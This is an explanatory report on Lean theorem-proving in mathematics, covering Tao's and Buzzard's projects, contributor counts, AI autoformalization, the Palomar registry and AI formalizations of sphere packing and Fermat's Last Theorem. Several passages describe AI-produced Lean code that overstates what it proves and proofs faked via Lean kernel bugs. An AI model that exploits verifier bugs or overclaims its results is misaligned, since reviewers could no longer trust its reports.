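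Kontorovich and Tao organize a project called PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, or PNT+. The prime number theorem is the result that the number of primes up to x is approximately x / log x, meaning that their ratio tends to 1 as x grows. People had already formalized it in other proof assistants, but Mathlib did not have it. Kontorovich explains in his slides that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would need related results about primes. The project began on 31 January 2024 and had a proof of the basic theorem by 8 April.

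The next goal was to bound the error. With a more precise approximation than x / log x, the classical bound on the error is a constant times

x · exp(−c √(log x))

for some positive c. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) lists an explicit error bound among the project's future goals.

In June 2025 the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, hosted a two-week Lean workshop in New York for 57 graduate students, postdocs and other early-career researchers. Its article about the workshop, *From Trust to Verification*, quotes Kontorovich as saying that the participants' work allowed him to put in the last step of the proof. He was apparently referring to a version of the theorem with a "medium" error term, weaker than the classical one, since the project had proved the basic theorem a year earlier. The Lean community's *Simons Foundation Lean Workshop*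 says that nine people worked on the medium version and that the proof was complete about a month later. That September, Lichtman and Han (2025) announced in *Gauss* that their AI agent had completed the strong version, a challenge Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024.

*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* reports that PNT+ had 75 contributors by September 2026 and that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had 18 authors. The two figures are not quite comparable, because not every contributor becomes an author. The 75 may not all have been mathematicians either, since Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that software engineers had volunteered a few hours on weekends.

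It is also difficult to say how many of them came because of Tao. Kontorovich had worked on formalization for several years before the project began, and he led the workshop with Antoine Chambert-Loir and Heather Macbeth. The famous mathematician in the Simons Foundation article's history of Lean is Scholze, and the article does not mention Tao.

### Reactions to the Equational Theories Project

Some mathematicians doubted that Tao's next large project was worth doing. Hartnett reports that Buzzard was fascinated by the social experiment but bored by the mathematics, which he found elementary and weird. The mathematician John Baez said the project seemed "like a colossal waste of time" to him, but admitted that he felt the same way about college football, which plenty of people like.

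Tao had chosen the problem mainly to test a way of working. He compared it to experimental physics, where large teams with different skills produce data that theorists can use. A problem with 22 million small questions suited this purpose even if few mathematicians cared about the answers.

The project did produce some new mathematics. Group cohomology describes, among other things, when a group can be enlarged in certain ways. While looking for counterexamples, the participants developed a version for magmas. Tao asked Baez, an expert on cohomology, whether anyone had seen it before, and Baez had never encountered it. This is some evidence that the construction was new, though not that it will be important.

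Few people were more committed to Lean than Buzzard, so if the mathematics bored even him, the project was unlikely to persuade number theorists or geometers that Lean would help with their own research. A later project within PNT+ may be more useful to them. *The Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network* (2026) describes an effort to formalize and connect many results with explicit numerical bounds, so that when someone improves one bound, software can update the others that depend on it.

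### Attention before and after Tao

Lean had already attracted a good deal of attention before Tao started. Buzzard (2021) reported in *Xena project blog stats/stuff* that his blog had 42,000 views in 2019 and 95,000 in 2020. A post about Scholze drew 6,000 views the day after it appeared.

Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had asked the formalization community in December 2020 to check a difficult theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in July 2022. It gave mathematicians a reason to be interested in formalization beyond checking proofs. Alper quotes Scholze as saying that the work made him realize that the key step in his own proof was a reduction from a non-convex problem over the real numbers to a convex one over the integers. Tao's first two formalizations produced no comparable insight.

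According to the Simons Foundation's article, a $20 million donation for a center at Carnegie Mellon University focused on Lean also came in the fall of 2021. Discussions about turning Lean's development into a nonprofit began a week later, and neither they nor the donation depended on Tao.

Tao's arrival still attracted attention. On 21 November, Lean FRO's *Monthly Community Meeting* (2023) listed his Maclaurin formalization among the month's developments. A blog run by mathematicians, SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN*, mentioned it that month alongside Buzzard's grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and added the PFR project a few days later. The Lean FRO named PFR as one of three noteworthy examples in mathematics in its first-year review. Hartnett writes that by 2024 Tao was the most prominent public voice for machine-assisted mathematics. According to the National Academies (2026)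 program, Tao gave the opening talk at a workshop on formalization and AI in July 2026.

Most of these organizations and writers were already interested in Lean. The list shows that Tao was newsworthy. He surely reached people Buzzard had not, but the list does not show what those people did next.

Lars Ericson, a participant in the December 2023 discussion, expected Tao's example to matter. He argued that Lean would follow an adoption curve like TeX's, and that Tao had shown a leading mathematician could go from beginner to state-of-the-art work in 58 days. But volunteers wrote most of the PFR code, and a mathematician without them would have had to write far more than Tao did or settle for a smaller theorem.

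### Counting contributors

The best dated figures are counts of Mathlib's contributors, though they are rough. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) gives 73. In January 2024, Moritz Firsching counted about 425 different names across the Lean 3 and Lean 4 versions, with a few people listed twice under different spellings. He posted the count in *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, a thread started by Levinson (2024). Rothgang's slides *Growing mathlib*, from about autumn 2025, give 650.

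If these counts are comparable, Mathlib gained about seven contributors a month between the 2019 and 2024 figures and about eleven a month afterward. Its annual growth rate, however, fell from roughly 50% to under 30%. The same figures can therefore support the argument that growth sped up after Tao began or that it slowed. There is also no count from just before October 2023, and the move to Lean 4 finished that summer, so any change could have had other causes.

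A running total also includes people who have left. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that the number of contributors was rising while the amount of code added each month was not. He wrote that this might be because an old contributor stopped for every new one who started.

Other evidence has similar limits. Alper put membership of the Lean Zulip at over 10,000 in January 2025, but without an earlier figure, this doesn't show whether membership changed. *Plus* reports that most people at the first Big Proof meeting in 2017 were computer scientists, whereas the 2025 meeting attracted many leading mathematicians. That is a real shift, but it happened over eight years.

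*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) surveyed people about their experience with Lean, how often they used it and which AI tools they used. Their answers to these questions don't show why they started using Lean. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) notes particularly strong recent growth in the number of Lean users, in a section on why formal mathematics is still unpopular. It attributes the unpopularity to proof assistants being hard to learn and mainly for certifying results, while most mathematicians care more about communicating ideas.

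### What mathematicians say drew them to Lean

Jarod Alper, an algebraic geometer at the University of Washington who generally dislikes computers, became curious about Lean around 2021. He found it finicky and soon gave up on learning it alone. In spring 2022 he started a group for undergraduates to learn Lean together, which had run more than twenty projects by January 2025. In an essay, he compares Lean's success to that of a social network that wins because it attracted more users at first. He also credits influential figures such as Buzzard, but mentions Tao only as the leader of particular projects.

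Kontorovich began in about 2020 because of the nature of his field. Proofs in analytic number theory can run to scores of pages, and one wrong minus sign can ruin the result. He wanted software that would keep track of the details. He expects other mathematicians to follow when it saves them time, and he proposes a measure for this, the formalization factor:

(time to discover and formalize a result) / (time to discover it and write it up in LaTeX)

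In September 2025 he estimated that working in Lean took perhaps 10 or perhaps 100 times as long, depending on the field and the person. Once that factor falls below 1, he expects nearly everyone to switch voluntarily, as mathematicians did with LaTeX around 1990. He thinks getting there depends mainly on a larger library, which AI could help to build. If he is right, a famous example could do little by itself to bring mathematicians to Lean while the work still took ten times as long.

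AI changed this for Mitchell Taylor, who works on partial differential equations. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, Taylor (2026) traces his interest to a colleague, Jaume de Dios Pont. De Dios Pont had seen AI progress firsthand at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2023 and expected AI to become extremely powerful within a few years. The two guessed that AI would be able to write code before it could prove theorems, and that Lean would therefore become useful. Neither knew any Lean, so de Dios Pont taught a course on it in fall 2025.

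Taylor attended and reckons he was probably the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of lessons were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. In February 2026 de Dios Pont suggested trying AI formalization, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean. Taylor does not mention Tao in his account of how he became interested. Tao may still have influenced him indirectly, since people do not always know who made a subject respectable among their colleagues.

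Courses have begun to cater to people like Taylor. In August 2026 PIMS, a Canadian mathematics institute, offered faculty a three-day workshop on using Lean with AI tools that required no experience of Lean. Taylor's collaborator Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March 2026. He has since produced several million lines of it with AI, more than all of Mathlib, though not of comparable quality. In March, Taylor found it hard to convince colleagues that anything had changed. By November, more than a dozen people in his research community had verified their papers.

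## What Tao and Buzzard ask of Lean code written by AI

Liehr's millions of lines were part of a wider change in 2026, when AI systems became good at autoformalization, translating ordinary written mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, had not expected in April to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that by October he had formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean. By comparison, Thomas Hales, whose talk had led Buzzard to Lean in 2017, needed about 20 work-years of human labor and 500,000 lines to formalize the Kepler conjecture, according to a guest post on Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

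According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao wrote on 21 June that AI was finishing almost every task in his project on explicit bounds in number theory within hours. Volunteers had recently needed weeks. But the AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and often used the wrong level of abstraction, so reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

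The ability to write Lean was no longer scarce, but someone still had to work out what the code proved and whether anyone else could use it. Most of what Tao and Buzzard now ask for concerns those two tasks.

Tao also writes Lean with AI himself. In March 2026 he published a video in which he formalized a proof with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to a commenter on *Terence Tao* (helloplanets, 2026), a discussion-site post sharing the video, when Tao told the agent to do the whole proof at once, it ran for 45 minutes, crashed the machine and produced nothing. He then broke the proof into steps, much as a blueprint does for volunteers. In another video, *Golfing and stylistically aligning a proof using Claude Code*, Tao demonstrates how to shorten a Lean proof and tidy its style with the same agent.

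### Palomar

By August 2026 many AI-generated proofs came with Lean code, but people who did not know Lean could not easily tell whether the code proved what its authors claimed. On 18 August Tao announced a registry to help with this, in *Palomar* (Tao, 2026). According to the Lean website, the Lean FRO developed the registry with Carnegie Mellon's new Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, and Kim Morrison launched it. Tao, Morrison, Jeremy Avigad and Taylor's colleague de Dios Pont are on its scientific advisory board.

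Tao describes Palomar as roughly a preprint server for Lean proofs. Each entry records a snapshot of a GitHub repository, which must contain:

- a challenge file, which states the results in Lean and is short enough for a person to read
- a solution module, which contains the proofs and can be any length
- a file called `formalization.yaml`, which describes the results in plain language. Palomar's template also has a place in it for authorship and the use of automation.

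Tao tested the process with his own formalization of the proof of Sendov's conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree at least 2 whose zeros are all complex numbers of absolute value at most 1. It states that every zero of such a polynomial has a zero of the derivative within distance 1. A challenge file might look like this (an illustration, not Tao's file):

```
theorem sendov (p : Polynomial ℂ) (hdeg : 2 ≤ p.natDegree)
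    (hp : ∀ z, p.IsRoot z → ‖z‖ ≤ 1) :
    ∀ z, p.IsRoot z →
      ∃ w, p.derivative.IsRoot w ∧ ‖z - w‖ ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The solution module supplies the proof that `sorry` stands in for here. To know what Tao proved, a reader has to understand only these few lines, but they are easy to get wrong. The statement would be false without the condition on the degree, because the derivative of the polynomial z has no zeros. If the statement also required, say, a degree of at least a million, it would be true but would no longer be Sendov's conjecture.

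Palomar runs two checks. A tool called Comparator confirms mechanically that the solution module compiles and proves exactly the results in the challenge file. Comparator would not detect the extra condition if both files contained it. A large language model therefore compares the challenge file with the plain-language description, and checks that the repository meets some minimal standards. The model's result can vary between runs. It is hard to say how reliably it would catch a slip like the one Tao described earlier in the year, where an exponent written as 3/2 evaluated to 1.

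Tao's formalization passed both checks. He found the process thorough but achievable. He said AI agents were good at the mechanical parts of a submission, but still strongly recommended that a person review the submission. He also stressed that Palomar is "not a peer-reviewed journal". Its checks fall well short of a human referee's judgment of whether a result is new, interesting and accurate.

### Buzzard's four questions

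In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Buzzard used the release as his main example a month later, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Counting papers instead of problems, he gives a total of 722, about 45% of them with some Lean code. He wants people to ask four questions about any Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one, before they call a theorem correct:

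1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions. Buzzard expected no failures among the remaining tests, but comparing statements had already shown that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

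People can misstate a theorem by accident. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement if nobody claims to have proved it.

A Lean expert would spot that error in a moment, but some statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Just stating what is on the list takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones that belong to no infinite family. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence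 that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and should have no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

Compiling the code can also be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine quickly ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

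Lean code that compiles may still rest on an extra assumption. For example, Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a bug outside the kernel. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed one beyond the usual three, which would have given anyone who checked reason to be suspicious.

A bug in the kernel itself is harder to detect. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used one to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the report, but the exploit worked even with Comparator, according to the release notes for Lean (2026).

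The usual protection is to run a proof through several independent checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. In November people used it on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

Hales considers whether Lean's logic is sound. It is based on a form of type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate set theory into a type theory similar to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. These translations should reassure a mathematician who trusts set theory, though they do not rule out mistakes in the software. Hales thinks consistency and reliability are what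 matter about mathematics.

In practice, the statements may cause trouble more often than the kernel. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, AI agents asked Buzzard's questions about 26 Lean files on an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the agents corrected thirteen sentences on the site that overstated what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled in the latest version of Lean. The sample is small, and the reviewers were also AI.

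### Sphere packing and code that nobody reuses

In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) endorses the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Lichtman launched in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code. On 16 October Buzzard, Commelin and five others responded on Buzzard's blog. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also want to see nearly all of mathematics formalized, and expect AI to do much of the work. They object to doing it as fast as possible, because a formalization has little value if nobody uses it. They speak only for themselves, and note that some of their closest colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalization with AI. Massot is not among the authors and does not seem to have stated a public view on the question.

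Their main example is sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016. In 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began a Lean formalization that they wanted others to be able to read, maintain and reuse. Math, Inc., the company behind the AI agent Gauss, filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s in late 2025 and then stopped writing to the team. The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* reports that Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, met Hariharan on 30 January 2026 and told him that Gauss had finished dimension 8.

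The team was shocked but impressed. They checked the code, agreed to announce the result jointly with the company, and asked for volunteers to help clean it up so that they could merge it. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), an April paper by the team and one member of Math, Inc., explains why the cleanup was hard. Starting from the team's blueprint and Lean code, Gauss had taken the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. Cutting that to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Gauss tended to repeat an argument where a person would have turned it into a reusable lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of results already in Mathlib.

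By October the team had found that cleaning up the code wasn't worth the effort. They threw the code away and went back to formalizing the 8-dimensional result properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project, and write that it contributed nothing to mathematics beyond demonstrating the technology. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so he is close to the dispute. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) presents the work as a historic achievement that greatly sped up the verification, and adds that Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks from the original paper alone. The April paper takes a position between the two, calling the proof a unique achievement but saying that Gauss took a more direct route that did not fully meet the project's aims. Nobody had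 doubted Viazovska's theorem, so confirming it gave the team little of what they wanted.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic announced its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, over five times as much code as Mathlib contains. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the agents chose what to prove next from a graph of theorem statements, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines came from failed early attempts.

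Buzzard, who had been leading his own formalization since 2024, praised the result. He told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof had many layers. He thought the same techniques would find errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. But he did not intend to stop his own project, which formalizes a more modern proof. Six weeks later he and his coauthors wrote that Anthropic's code probably had little ongoing value.

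These two judgments are hard to reconcile fully. Buzzard may have been praising AI's ability to build on earlier AI-written layers, which the 11-day proof demonstrated. The October post is about whether mathematicians will want to use the code, and 13 million lines written for a single theorem are unappealing to build on.

The October paper also gives an example where correctness mattered more. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came with a written proof that the paper calls mostly incomprehensible. The Lean version left little doubt that the result was right. The paper still calls it a mixed blessing, partly because of a dispute over credit and partly because attention to correctness alone may discourage people from trying to understand the problem.

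Their strongest claim is that a bad formalization of existing results is worse than none. They fear it could discourage good research and be difficult to recover from later. The sphere-packing case only partly supports this, because the team lost time but could discard the code and carry on. Code can also be useful without being reusable. Taylor formalized his papers to check whether they were correct, and the code served that purpose even if nobody opens it again. The objection is more persuasive against a plan to spend millions of dollars on a library for everyone.

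*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes the ten values that the authors set out for such a library. Contributors should generalize theorems, avoid duplication, review additions in public and keep the code compatible with new versions of Lean and Mathlib. They should not accept bad code in the hope of fixing it later. The authors ask for support for both Mathlib and Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes and other AIs review, and do not insist that people write everything. They think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years if the work is organized well.

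### Where their emphasis differs

Tao and Buzzard agree that a successful compile is not enough, and both want a person to look at the theorem statements in the code. Palomar's checks cover much of what Buzzard asks in his first three questions, but the July bug showed that Comparator could not always settle the fourth, which is about the kernel.

Both also think that mathematics loses something when AI companies care only about whether a problem is solved. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued in a declaration, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that using mathematical problems as benchmarks for AI harms the subject. The day before, Tao (2026) had written on Mastodon that AI could now reach the goal of solving a problem "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". Neither text is about Lean. Buzzard and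 his coauthors made a similar complaint when they wrote that OpenAI's October papers were written with little regard for readers.

Tao and Buzzard differ more in what they ask of the code itself. Palomar is meant to make clear what a repository proves, and Tao welcomes submissions by people, AI or both, with solutions of any length, even if nobody wants to reuse them. Anthropic's 13 million lines could qualify if the repository met the technical requirements. Buzzard and his coauthors would not want code like that in a library.

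This fits Tao's original interest in Lean as a way for strangers to collaborate without having to trust each other. Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* excerpts an interview in which he made the point again. Buzzard has spent years helping to build a library, and correct but clumsy proofs make more work for the people who maintain it.

The difference is easy to exaggerate. Tao complained about bloated AI proofs in June, and Buzzard's November questions are all about correctness. Avigad and Morrison helped write the October post and also sit on Palomar's advisory board.
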